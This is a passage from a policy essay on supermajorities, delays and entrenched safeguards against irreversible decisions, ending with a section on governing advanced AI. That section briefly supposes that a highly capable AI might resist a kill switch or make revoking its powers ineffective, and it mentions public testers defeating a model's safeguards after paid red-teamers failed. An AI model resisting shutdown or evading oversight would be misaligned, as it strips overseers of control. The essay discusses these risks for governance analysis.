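The German political scientist Tine Stein would give a separate body the power to delay bills. As Ekeli describes her proposal, an ecological council would review bills and could delay those that threaten serious environmental harm. Members would serve a single nine-year term, so they would not have to worry about re-election.

But the legislature would choose the council's members, and Ekeli objects that parties would pick their own supporters, especially if the council could delay bills for a long time. He also objects that Stein doesn't specify how long the council could delay a bill. The first objection is more serious, because a majority that controlled the council would have little reason to let it delay the majority's own bills. A one-third rule avoids this problem by giving the power to delay bills to legislators whom the majority did not choose.

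Parliaments have created 19 committees, commissioners and other bodies for the future or future generations, and Averchenkova and colleagues count 15 still active in 2026. Most can only advise. In 2001 Israel created a commissioner who could delay legislation to give an opinion on it, but parliament abolished the post after one term, amid complaints about its cost and its interference in the work of committees. Hungary created an ombudsman with comparable powers in 2007 and demoted the office in 2011, while replacing its whole constitution.

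The Welsh commissioner for future generations, by contrast, has no power to delay decisions. Public bodies that reject the commissioner's recommendations have to explain why. Even so, the commissioner helped stop a £1.4 billion motorway extension in 2019, and the first minister said the law that created the office had been instrumental in the decision.

These cases are too few to prove much, but Averchenkova and colleagues find that future-focused bodies often attract criticism when they intervene in decisions. This is a serious problem for a suspensive veto, because a majority whose decision is delayed can abolish the veto unless it is hard to repeal.

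### Voting more than once

A rule can also slow a decision by making everyone vote again. For Brexit, Rogoff suggested holding two referendums at least two years apart and then requiring 60% of the House of Commons to agree. Requiring a second vote as well as a higher threshold protects against brief majorities as well as narrow ones. If support for leaving were 62% one year and 48% the next, a single vote in the first year with a 60% threshold would approve leaving, but a rule requiring two simple majorities in a row would not.

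In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, voters may rush to leave, even when staying forever would be best, because they expect others will soon vote to leave anyway. Requiring two simple majorities in a row prevents this without the very high threshold that a single vote can need.

After a vote to stay, a yes vote can only make leaving possible at the next vote, so nobody has anything to gain from it today. People in the model can't predict their later interests, so they all compare the same expected futures. If staying forever is better on average, they all vote no.

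This explanation depends heavily on people not knowing who will gain later. If those who gain today expect to gain next year too, they have a reason to vote yes at the first stage, and the second vote is more likely to repeat the result of the first.

Requiring two consecutive majorities can cause needless delay. Suppose the last vote went against leaving, but this year 90% of people would gain so much that leaving at once would be right. They still have to wait until next year, when only 45% might gain. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that when leaving is sometimes the best choice, no rule requiring two consecutive majorities produces the ideal policy, whatever size the majorities must be. Two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities, because higher thresholds make such delays more likely.

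Their other proposal is a two-sided margin. With a margin of 60%, the electorate leaves if at least 60% vote to leave and stays permanently if at most 40% do. Any result in between leads to another vote. In the model, the electorate stays whatever the margin if it is best never to leave and the future matters enough. If leaving is sometimes best, the right margin can also avoid needless delay.

The second result depends on some people voting for something they don't want. In a period when only 30% of voters would gain from leaving, Moldovanu and Rosar's solution requires two in seven of those who would lose to vote yes, which brings the total to exactly half and keeps the option open. Real voters would be more likely to vote for what they want, and the electorate would then lose the option for good.

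A promise to stay permanently is also hard to keep. Moldovanu and Rosar think a large defeat for Leave might settle the matter, since Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, said before the referendum that losing 52–48 would leave "unfinished business". But a later majority could reopen the question. In the mosquito case, a permanent refusal would be undesirable anyway, because a safer variety might become available.

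Suppose support for an irreversible step is 54% in the first year, 57% in the second and 62% in the third, and that voters and their parliament always divide in the same way. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | First year: 54% | Second year: 57% | Third year: 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple majority | Approved | | |
| One 60% majority | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Two simple majorities in a row | First yes | Approved | |
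| Two 60% majorities in a row | Refused | Refused | First yes |
| Two referendums two years apart, then 60% of parliament | First yes | Wait | Approved |
| Two-sided margin of 60% | Vote again | Vote again | Approved |
| Delay by one-third, with an election before the second year's vote | Postponed | Approved | |

If a third of the legislature demanded a referendum in the first year instead, the step would pass whether the vote came one or two years later. With steadily growing support, most of these rules differ only in how long they take. But if support stalled at 57%, two simple majorities would still approve the step in the second year, while a 60% threshold would block it indefinitely and the two-sided margin would lead to one vote after another.

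Requiring a second vote also protects against honest mistakes. In the earlier example, five actors vote every year on a harmful step, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Under simple majority rule, the chance that they approve the step at least once in ten years is about 8%. Requiring two simple majorities in a row cuts this to about 0.07%, lower than the 0.5% when four of the five must agree in a single vote. A good step would pass in the first two votes about 98% of the time. These figures assume errors in one year are independent of errors in the next. If all five actors rely on the same mistaken study both times, the second vote adds very little protection.

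### Powers that expire

Sometimes a government has to act before anyone can deliberate. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposes letting it act quickly but making its emergency powers increasingly hard to extend. After a terrorist attack, a president could use these powers alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend them for about two months by simple majority, for two more with 60% of the vote, and for another two with 70%. After that, every extension would need 80%.

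In a chamber of 100, 50 members could end the powers at first, then 41, then 31 and finally 21. If support ran through the same sequence, the first extension would pass with 54%, but the powers would lapse when only 57% voted for the second. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

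Here the powers end by default, so the minority can stop something already under way. This helps when harm builds up gradually, but not when a step has permanent effects from the first day. Vermeule's worry that legislators would approve the first stage too easily also applies.

An escalator could govern repeated releases of mosquitoes that die out after a few generations, since each new batch would need permission. But a rising threshold makes less sense there than it does for emergency powers. Emergencies are supposed to end, so a long one deserves increasing suspicion. A programme that has released mosquitoes safely for five years has given people more reason to trust it, but the rising threshold would let 21 opponents end it.

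### Deliberation in place of a higher bar

Schwartzberg would rather improve the judgments behind the votes than raise the voting threshold. She thinks citizens' judgments deserve equal weight but need to develop "through deliberation and over time" before people vote. A constitution therefore shouldn't leave fundamental questions to a hasty referendum or a quick vote of the legislature. She recommends "complex-majoritarian institutions", which could take various forms but would all help people reach reflective judgments before a majority decides. Ekeli uses her argument to defend delays and referendums.

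She objects that supermajority rules protect powerful minorities as well as vulnerable ones. For example, US senators used the filibuster against civil rights laws. A delay is fairer in this respect because an entrenched minority can't use it forever, although Finland's experience suggests that repeated delays can come close to a veto.

British Columbia's attempt at electoral reform is one of Schwartzberg's examples. A citizens' assembly of 160 people, chosen almost at random, spent six weekends learning about electoral systems and another six deliberating, with public hearings in between. It seems odd that, after so much deliberation, the assembly's proposal failed in the 2005 referendum with 57.7% support because the threshold was 60%.

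But when the province voted again on the same voting system in 2009, only 39% supported it. The campaign and the wording of the question had changed, so this does not prove that the first majority was mistaken. Still, if the reform had been irreversible, a simple majority in 2005 would have committed the province to a system that most voters rejected four years later. Requiring a second vote would have prevented this without a supermajority. The case also suggests that deliberation by 160 people cannot replace deliberation by the wider public.

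Delay and discussion work best when the majority is uninformed or its enthusiasm is temporary. They do much less for a minority whose losses the majority already understands. If 60 people would gain one unit each from a release and 40 would lose two units each, the 60 may still vote for it after two years of discussion. Protecting the 40 would take compensation, votes weighted by stakes, or a higher voting threshold.

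### When waiting gains nothing

A delay is worth little if nobody learns anything during it. In the mosquito example, waiting a year was worth 3,000 lives if the trials reported in time and 1,000 if they did not, compared with 2,000 for releasing at once. If the probability that they report in time is *s*, waiting is worth

3,000*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000 + 2,000*s*

This is more than 2,000 only if *s* is above one-half. A minority that demands a delay should therefore be able to name the study it is waiting for and say when that study will probably be finished. Waiting is futile if the only way to learn the answer is to release the mosquitoes.

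Ekeli's postponement until after an election fits this requirement badly, because elections don't follow research timetables. A bill that comes up a month before an election might wait only a few weeks, too short for a trial, while one that comes up just after an election might wait four or five years, even if a trial had produced results after one. His referendum, with its two-year limit, is more suitable. A delay that ended when a named inquiry reported would be better still, if it also had a final deadline.

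During a long wait, malaria may also spread too widely for any release to eliminate it. If the chance of that is 10% a year and an election is four years away, the chance that a release will still work after the election is about 66%. Waiting for the election is then worth at most 1,970 lives, slightly less than releasing at once, even before counting the people who die of malaria in the extra years.

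A delay also achieves little if it binds only one of several actors. If a neighbouring country releases the same mosquitoes while the assembly is still deliberating, they will cross the border anyway.

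## Should a safeguard against irreversible loss be made hard to repeal?

A rule that restrains a majority is only as strong as the procedure for repealing it. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 normally required two-thirds of all MPs, 434 of 650, to vote for an early election. In October 2019 MPs backed one by 299 votes to 70, which was not enough. The next day they passed a short bill, which needed only a simple majority, to set an election date, and Britain voted in December.

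If the mosquito assembly bans releases by ordinary law, the ban lasts only until 51 members vote to lift it. Entrenching the ban would make it last longer, even if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Forms of entrenchment

The usual way to make a safeguard hard to repeal is to require more votes to repeal it. The assembly could put its ban in the constitution and require 67 votes to remove it. Some constitutions have several tiers, with some provisions harder to amend than others. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, give the example of Ghana, where changing basic rights requires a referendum and several other steps.

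A waiting period allows a change only if the majority for it lasts. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it has to pass the same amendment twice, with an election in between. Rogers and Bisarya like this arrangement because a party that wins one election can't rewrite the rules before it faces the voters again.

An eternity clause forbids any amendment to the provisions it protects. Germany's protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in 28% of the 735 past and present constitutions he examined. Legislators can get around many of them by repealing the eternity clause first and then amending whatever it protected.

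A legislature can also try to entrench an ordinary statute by including a provision that bars its repeal for 20 years or requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it. American courts have generally held that later legislatures can ignore such a provision.

### New York's forests and Germany's Article 20a

In 1894 New York's voters approved a constitution that requires the state's forest preserve, now in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains, to be "forever kept as wild forest lands". The clause has been described as the "strongest state land conservation measure in the nation" (quoted in New York State Bar Association, 2020).

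New York can amend its constitutional protection for the forest preserve without a supermajority. According to Ballotpedia's *New York Amendment 6, Exchange of Adirondack Park Land Amendment (1983)*, an amendment needs a simple majority in two successive legislative sessions before it goes to the voters. Voters approved the first exception in 1913, which Terrie says allowed reservoirs on up to 3% of the preserve. Protect the Adirondacks' *Article XIV, Section 1 of NYS Constitution has been amended 17 times* reports 17 amendments between 1938 and 2017.

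Several of these exceptions were good for the forest. In 1983 the state gave up about ten acres and received about 200. In 2025 voters let an Olympic ski complex use 323 acres, and the New York State Senate's *Voters Approve Harckham, Jones Proposition 1 Benefitting Famed Sports Complex* (2025) reports that the state can add 2,500 acres to the preserve in return. The measure won by 52% to 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *New York 2025 ballot measures*, so a 55% threshold would have blocked the exchange. Having to win a statewide vote probably gave officials a reason to offer more land than they took.

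The clause also restrains officials between votes. In *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2021), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the state could not cut down thousands of trees for snowmobile trails without a constitutional amendment. But entrenching a safeguard doesn't ensure that anyone enforces it. The ski complex had already violated the clause before the 2025 vote made it legal, as Protect the Adirondacks' *New York State Voters Pass Article 14 Constitutional Amendment* (2025) acknowledges.

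Making a safeguard hard to repeal can also make small exceptions difficult. Ballotpedia's *New York Forest Preserve Land Bank Amendment (2017)* explains that using preserve land for a road or a well required a statewide vote each time, and that the 2017 amendment was meant to reduce the need for these votes.

Article 20a of Germany's constitution, added in 1994, gives the state a broad duty to protect the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. Repealing it would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the eternity clause, which puts some principles beyond amendment, does not cover it. It gives nobody a personal right to sue and doesn't specify how much protection is enough. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to set clearer emissions targets for the years after 2030, because delay could force harsh restrictions on people later. The judges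 based the ruling on individuals' basic rights and found no breach of Article 20a.

Versteeg and Zackin use data from national and US state constitutions to challenge the idea that constitutions exist mainly to entrench broad principles. New York's experience supports them. Its clause is specific and voters amend it often, yet it has blocked things officials wanted to do.

### One lapse may be enough

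Suppose the assembly's ban has a 5% chance of repeal each year. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If entrenchment cuts the yearly chance of repeal to 1%, the ban's chance of lasting 20 years rises to 82%.

Supporters of a release would still need to win only once. If the assembly lifts its ban for two years and somebody releases the mosquitoes, the other 18 years of protection achieve nothing.

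A waiting period with a second vote helps here too. Suppose there is an election every four years, and the ban's opponents have a 20% chance of winning each one. Over five elections, the chance that they win at least once is 67%, but the chance that they win two in a row is only 13%. If a party that has just won has an even chance of winning again, the chance of two wins in a row rises to 32%.

The real risk of repeal is unlikely to stay constant, because it rises when the forbidden thing becomes valuable, as could happen with minerals in Antarctica. An entrenched clause can also disappear along with the rest of the constitution. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton have estimated that half of national constitutions last no more than 19 years, equivalent to a yearly risk of ending of about 3.6%. At that rate, even a clause that nobody could amend would have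 only a 48% chance of lasting 20 years. Entrenchment is therefore more useful in countries where constitutions tend to last.

### Does the earth belong to the living?

The classic objection to entrenchment is that the dead have no right to rule the living. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not use it up. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years. After that, he thought, a law no longer had the consent of a majority, and enforcing it was "an act of force and not of right".

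Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can obstruct a majority that wants repeal. Entrenchment deliberately adds another obstacle, so his objection applies even more strongly to entrenched laws.

Madison replied in 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that a government which expired at fixed intervals would lose public respect, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government at all. Property rights would be uncertain whenever the laws behind them were about to lapse. He added that the dead often leave benefits as well as burdens. If one generation borrows money to repel an invasion, it is fair for the next to help repay the debt.

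Madison argued that people tacitly consent to a law when they don't object to it. Without tacit consent, he thought, majority rule couldn't bind anyone who came of age until they expressly agreed to it. This is a good defence of ordinary laws that nobody tries to repeal, but it works less well for entrenched ones. If 60 members vote to lift the mosquito ban and fail because they need 67, nobody can infer their consent from silence.

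Later generations could object that an entrenched ban no longer suits their circumstances, which its makers could not foresee. Even if it does suit them, they could object that they did not choose it and can't easily replace it. Both objections are a problem for a ban meant to protect future people, because it overrides those people's choices for their own good.

Careful drafting does more to keep an entrenched rule from becoming outdated than to answer the objection that it binds people who had no say in it. A ban limited to protecting basic needs, such as clean water, is less likely to become outdated. Broad wording lets courts adapt the ban, though this mostly increases the power of judges rather than voters. Long public deliberation before adoption may make a rule wiser, but the rule still binds people born later, who took no part.

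### Other ways of binding the future

Entrenchment may not be unusual, since many decisions limit what later governments can do. The law professors Posner and Vermeule argue that an entrenched statute is no more objectionable than the other tools legislators use to shape future choices, such as creating agencies or giving laws expiry dates. Public borrowing also binds later governments, because a government that takes out a 30-year loan leaves its successors to repay it or face the consequences of default.

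The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport disagree. They argue, in a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), that a rule which stops later legislators from acting is in effect a constitutional amendment. A simple majority in Congress can't amend the US Constitution.

This reply depends on American law. A more general difference is that a loan makes some policies more expensive for later majorities, while an entrenched statute can block a majority that is willing to pay. Levinson and Sachs point out that obstacles to political change are common even without formal entrenchment, which makes it hard to tell when an obstacle is undemocratic.

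For irreversible decisions, Posner and Vermeule's comparison is more persuasive. If 51 members can release mosquitoes that will persist forever, it seems odd that 51 members may not ban releases for 20 years. But this could equally be a reason to require more than 51 votes for both.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) similarly propose that entrenchment should generally be allowed only if a measure passes by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. If lifting the mosquito ban takes 67 votes, adopting it must also take 67. Otherwise 51 members could impose a rule that a later group of 66 could not remove.

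If entrenching a safeguard takes 67 of 100 votes, one with 60 supporters stays an ordinary law, which 51 members can repeal. The failed ban on killing sperm whales showed that a high threshold for adopting protection can allow irreversible harm. A sensible compromise would let a simple majority impose a temporary ban while its supporters tried to reach 67 votes for an entrenched one.

Symmetry also gives less assurance when seats don't reflect votes. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz party and its allies won about 53% of the party-list vote but more than two-thirds of the seats. They rewrote the constitution and required two-thirds majorities to change many of the new laws. Rogers and Bisarya call this tactic "harpooning", because the changes go in easily and are very hard to pull out.

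### Are supermajorities good constitution-makers?

Rappaport and McGinnis also defend the US Constitution as the work of supermajorities. In Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, Rappaport points out that its ratification took a supermajority of the states, and that even the Bill of Rights protects people only until a large enough supermajority amends it. They mainly argue that a supermajority requirement improves the quality of entrenched rules, which helps offset the risk of being stuck with a bad one. A narrow party can't enact its agenda alone, and supporters have to persuade people with different interests.

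The process doesn't always produce rules its defenders like. In Law & Liberty's *The Good Constitution and The Sixteenth and Seventeeth Amendments*, McGinnis and Rappaport admit that the amendments allowing a federal income tax and the direct election of senators are "not our favorite parts of the Constitution".

A more serious problem is that broad agreement among voters may not protect people who are excluded from voting. Women, enslaved people and most Native Americans had no vote on the original Constitution. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause until then.

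McGinnis and Rappaport accept that this exclusion was a grave failure but argue that later amendments ending slavery and extending the vote largely corrected it. But before the Civil War, the slave states had more than enough votes to block an amendment abolishing slavery, and the war killed more than 600,000 people.

Future generations can't vote on a safeguard meant to protect them, but they can't vote on releasing the mosquitoes either. Their absence is a reason to prefer whichever decision leaves them more able to choose for themselves.

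### Can a ban leave later generations freer?

If a 100-member assembly bans the release of mosquitoes and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban, 67 members could still lift it in 50 years' time. Even a unanimous assembly could not recall the mosquitoes once they had been released and spread everywhere. On this view, the ban restricts later generations less than the release would, although only the ban is a rule about what they may do.

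Jefferson's letter supports this argument. He denied that anyone could use up the land for several generations to come, because the land would then belong to the dead. Someone who wipes out a species does much the same thing. Madison, despite his objections, also liked the idea of a "salutary curb" on the unjust burdens one generation can impose on the next.

However, this argument supports having a ban, and entrenching the ban needs a further argument. An ordinary ban would leave each later assembly even freer, as long as none of them lifted it. Entrenchment keeps the decision open for people in 2080 by stopping an assembly in 2050 from releasing the mosquitoes. The people in 2050 lose some freedom for the benefit of later generations, which is easier to justify if they want to do something permanent than if they want to change a tax.

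The argument also assumes that lifting the ban later would be good enough. But people may die of malaria in the meantime, and the parasite may spread too far for a release to work. In these cases the ban also causes later generations a permanent loss.

### When the safeguard is a mistake

Entrenchment is in some tension with option value. Waiting makes sense because people will know more later, but an entrenched ban makes it harder for them to act on what they learn. Entrenchment is easiest to justify when later majorities are likely to repeal the ban for bad reasons, such as a brief panic or a quick profit. It does much more harm if they would repeal the ban mainly because trials had shown the mosquitoes to be safe.

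An eternity clause is the worst choice if the safeguard may be mistaken. Rogers and Bisarya describe how a clause in the Central African Republic's constitution that protected presidential term limits from amendment caused a constitutional crisis when the pandemic disrupted elections. They also warn that an inflexible constitution may encourage leaders to replace it. The country adopted a new constitution in 2023, which has no presidential term limits.

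Two situations show how the other designs compare. In the first, trials prove after five years that the mosquitoes are safe. Support for lifting the ban is then 55% and rises by one point a year. In the second, there are no new results, but for a single four-year term, beginning in the fifth year, 55% of members want to lift the ban. Malaria kills 1,000 people a year, and a release would stop those deaths at once.

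| Rule for lifting the ban | Deaths from delay if the mosquitoes are safe | Does the ban survive the brief majority? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | None | No |
| 51 votes twice, four years apart | 4,000 | Yes |
| 67 votes | 12,000 | Yes |
| No repeal, but the ban expires after 20 years | 15,000 | Yes |
| 51 votes if trials succeed, otherwise 67 | None | Yes |
| Eternity clause | 1,000 a year indefinitely | Yes |

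A sunset clause makes a ban expire unless members renew it. This is consistent with Jefferson's principle but poorly suited to irreversible risks, because supporters have to win every renewal. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the ban has a 59% chance of surviving five. The ban could also lapse because members are deadlocked over something else.

Scheduled review is safer because the ban stays in force unless somebody changes it. Fourteen US states ask their voters at regular intervals whether to hold a constitutional convention. A commission that reviewed the mosquito ban every few years would give people an occasion to reconsider it and help spread new evidence. But if repeal still took 67 votes, the commission could recommend a release that then failed with 55 votes in favor.

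Stated conditions for repeal look best in the table, partly because the example assumes that the assembly foresaw the right trials. In practice it might not, and a new strain of malaria could make a release urgent before the trials were finished. Keeping the 67-vote route open allows for some of these surprises. Rogers and Bisarya suggest another safety valve for changes to basic democratic rules. A majority could act at once with enough support from the opposition, or otherwise pass the change again after an election. The mosquito assembly could use the same two routes to lift its ban.

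Someone must also decide whether a condition has been met. If the current majority appoints the scientists who judge the trials, it can choose people likely to approve a release, and the ban becomes almost as easy to repeal as an ordinary law. The assembly could reduce this risk by letting the opposition appoint some of the scientists and requiring results from two independent laboratories. It should also relax the requirements if somebody finds a reliable way to recall the mosquitoes, since a release would then no longer be irreversible.

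## Who would have to win a vote on advanced AI?

There are few safeguards on advanced AI to entrench yet. In most countries, a company can build a more powerful model without anyone else's permission. A supermajority rule could therefore protect either the public or the companies, depending on which decision people are voting on and what the law allows when no proposal gets enough votes.

### Training, release and control

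In the United States, a company's managers decide when to start training an AI model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, regulators are moving towards requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These let the public see what a company plans to do, but they don't give anyone outside the company a vote.

Companies also make most decisions about release, although governments have some influence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models only if companies agree, as the former defence secretary Des Browne points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes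 the weights, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them.

No single institution decides whether to give AI systems powers that people can't take back. An army might let AI choose targets and a bank might let it move money, and both might later be unable to operate without it. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislatures can delegate to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them and revoke the delegation. An AI far more capable than its overseers could reverse that relationship, because it would understand them much better than they understood it. Even a unanimous vote to revoke its powers might then have no effect.

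Keeping the ability to stop an AI system may therefore be more useful than raising the threshold for giving it control. A bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. If such a switch worked reliably, giving an AI more control would be much easier to reverse than releasing the mosquitoes. But nobody knows whether the switch would work on a system capable enough to resist, and it couldn't undo what the system had already done.

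The timing of a vote also matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that governments must step in before training, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. But voters would also know least about the model at that point. If they voted after training but before release, they could study tests of the finished model, though by then it might already have done harm inside the company.

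### When the vote falls short

Suppose 55 of 100 senators want to change the law on AI, and that changing it takes 60 votes.

| Law today | What the 55 want | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may build unless stopped | Require a licence | Companies keep building without one |
| Building requires a licence | Abolish the licence | Companies still need one |
| States may regulate AI | Override state rules | State rules survive |

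In each row, 41 senators can block the change. The rule protects companies in the first row and people at risk from AI in the second.

Most bills in the US Senate need a three-fifths vote to end debate before they can pass. Congress has not passed a law requiring permission to build advanced AI, so for now this 60-vote rule mainly protects companies from federal regulation. If the president vetoes a bill, its supporters need two-thirds of each house to override the veto, which means 67 senators if all 100 vote.

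The Senate's 60-vote rule also protects state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block models but would also override state AI laws. Opponents of either provision could use the rule to block the whole bill. Budget bills are an exception because they can pass by simple majority. One such bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

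Many bills never get a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that two senators from opposing parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Leaders who control the timetable can block a bill even if it has enough support to pass.

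A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if everyone votes. But in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from a treaty limiting missile defences without a Senate vote. A president might therefore be able to withdraw alone from a treaty to halt AI that had needed 67 senators to approve it, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

Both sides in the AI debate can claim to be defending the status quo. Companies are free to build advanced AI, so requiring a licence would be a change. But nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and building it would be a much bigger change. Since the status quo can't settle which default is right, a better test is which mistake would be worse and harder to undo.

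### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto over punishing violators. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted there to be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so the Security Council could punish even a permanent member for secretly making bombs. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, would give them up once the system was working.

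The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned before international controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Ten of 12 members would have satisfied even a three-quarters rule. But the proposals went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Bernard Baruch, the American representative, wanted to remove. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

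The plan faced other obstacles besides the veto. The Soviet government distrusted foreign inspectors, was already working on a bomb, and would have had to accept an American monopoly in the meantime. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the provisions on punishment would add nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. His objection is strong because punishing a great power could mean war whatever the voting rule.

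If the negotiators failed to agree, every country remained free to build the bomb, so a country that wanted it could wait for the talks to collapse instead of having to win a vote. Anyone who wants a similar authority for AI faces the same difficulty, because the countries most able to build AI have to agree to the authority before it can outvote them.

### How much agreement is a consensus?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. By 2026 it had more than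 133,000 signatories, according to Rost.

Under the Statement, scientists and the public would each have a veto over lifting the ban. But the Statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban, by what vote, or how much scientific and public support would be needed to lift it. This is a serious gap, because the requirement of "broad societal consensus" on genome editing was also undefined, and it quickly disappeared.

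The number of signatures can't show whether there is a consensus, because people who disagree have no way to sign against. A survey of scientists would be better. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure. If "consensus" meant a simple majority and "safely" meant a risk below 10%, scientists would already have met the condition. If nine in ten researchers had to put the risk below 10%, they would fall far short.

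That survey is also a poor guide to opinion in 2026, after three years of rapid progress. More recently, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This is good evidence that concern is widespread among people who build AI, but they asked for the means to slow down, not a ban. Finke (2026) expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

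The result would also depend on who counts as an expert. Suppose 1,000 researchers vote on whether developers can build superintelligence safely. 40% of the 300 who specialise in AI safety say yes, as do 80% of the 700 who work on AI in general. Together, that is 68%, enough for a two-thirds majority. If the two groups count equally, the figure falls to 60%, which is too low. If only the specialists vote, it is 40%, less than even a simple majority. Each choice has a bias, because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to work on safety, while many of the other researchers have jobs or shares that depend on continued progress.

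Governments could appoint a council of experts instead. Finke considers asking it to forecast the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the halt. But governments might disagree with the council about how much risk is acceptable, or care more about unemployment than it does. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as explaining a model's outputs completely.

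Such tests are easier to check, but a system can pass one and still be unsafe. In an experiment Finke describes, well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy whatever test the council chose, whether or not their systems were safe.

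Measuring public buy-in is no simpler. In the institute's own American poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. These figures don't support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because some of the 95% may be undecided or want only modest rules. But if 64% want to wait, at most 36% are ready to go ahead, so a simple-majority rule would be enough to keep the ban. According to Hashim and colleagues, a poll by the newsletter Transformer in late 2026 found that American voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

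Americans are about 4% of the world's people, and Finke notes that there is little data on public opinion in most other countries. In a worldwide referendum with a two-thirds threshold, India and China could together block a proposal if nearly all their voters opposed it, since they have just over a third of the world's population. If each country had one vote, they would have two out of more than 190. A single vote could also reflect a passing mood, so it would be sensible to require two votes a few years apart before lifting a ban if restoring it later would do no good.

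### A treaty with two votes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than developers used for some well-known models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that they may remain the only members. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years but would have no vote.

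Scher and colleagues want few countries to control changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They also see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But either country could also block a tighter limit, which the treaty may need just to stay equally safe. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run at the legal limit in two years would achieve as much as one nine times larger does today.

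The treaty would restrict research to slow this progress, and the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency. The tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved them. If each country had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a necessary tightening, at least one would block it 19% of the time. Adding members would raise that figure but make the Council less likely to lift the halt by mistake, so the best size depends on which error is more dangerous.

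The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. If they lifted the halt too early, everyone else would face the consequences without having had a vote. This is hard to reconcile with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI, and they allow for more members later. A fairer council might protect nobody if one of the leading countries refused to join, as the Baruch Plan showed.

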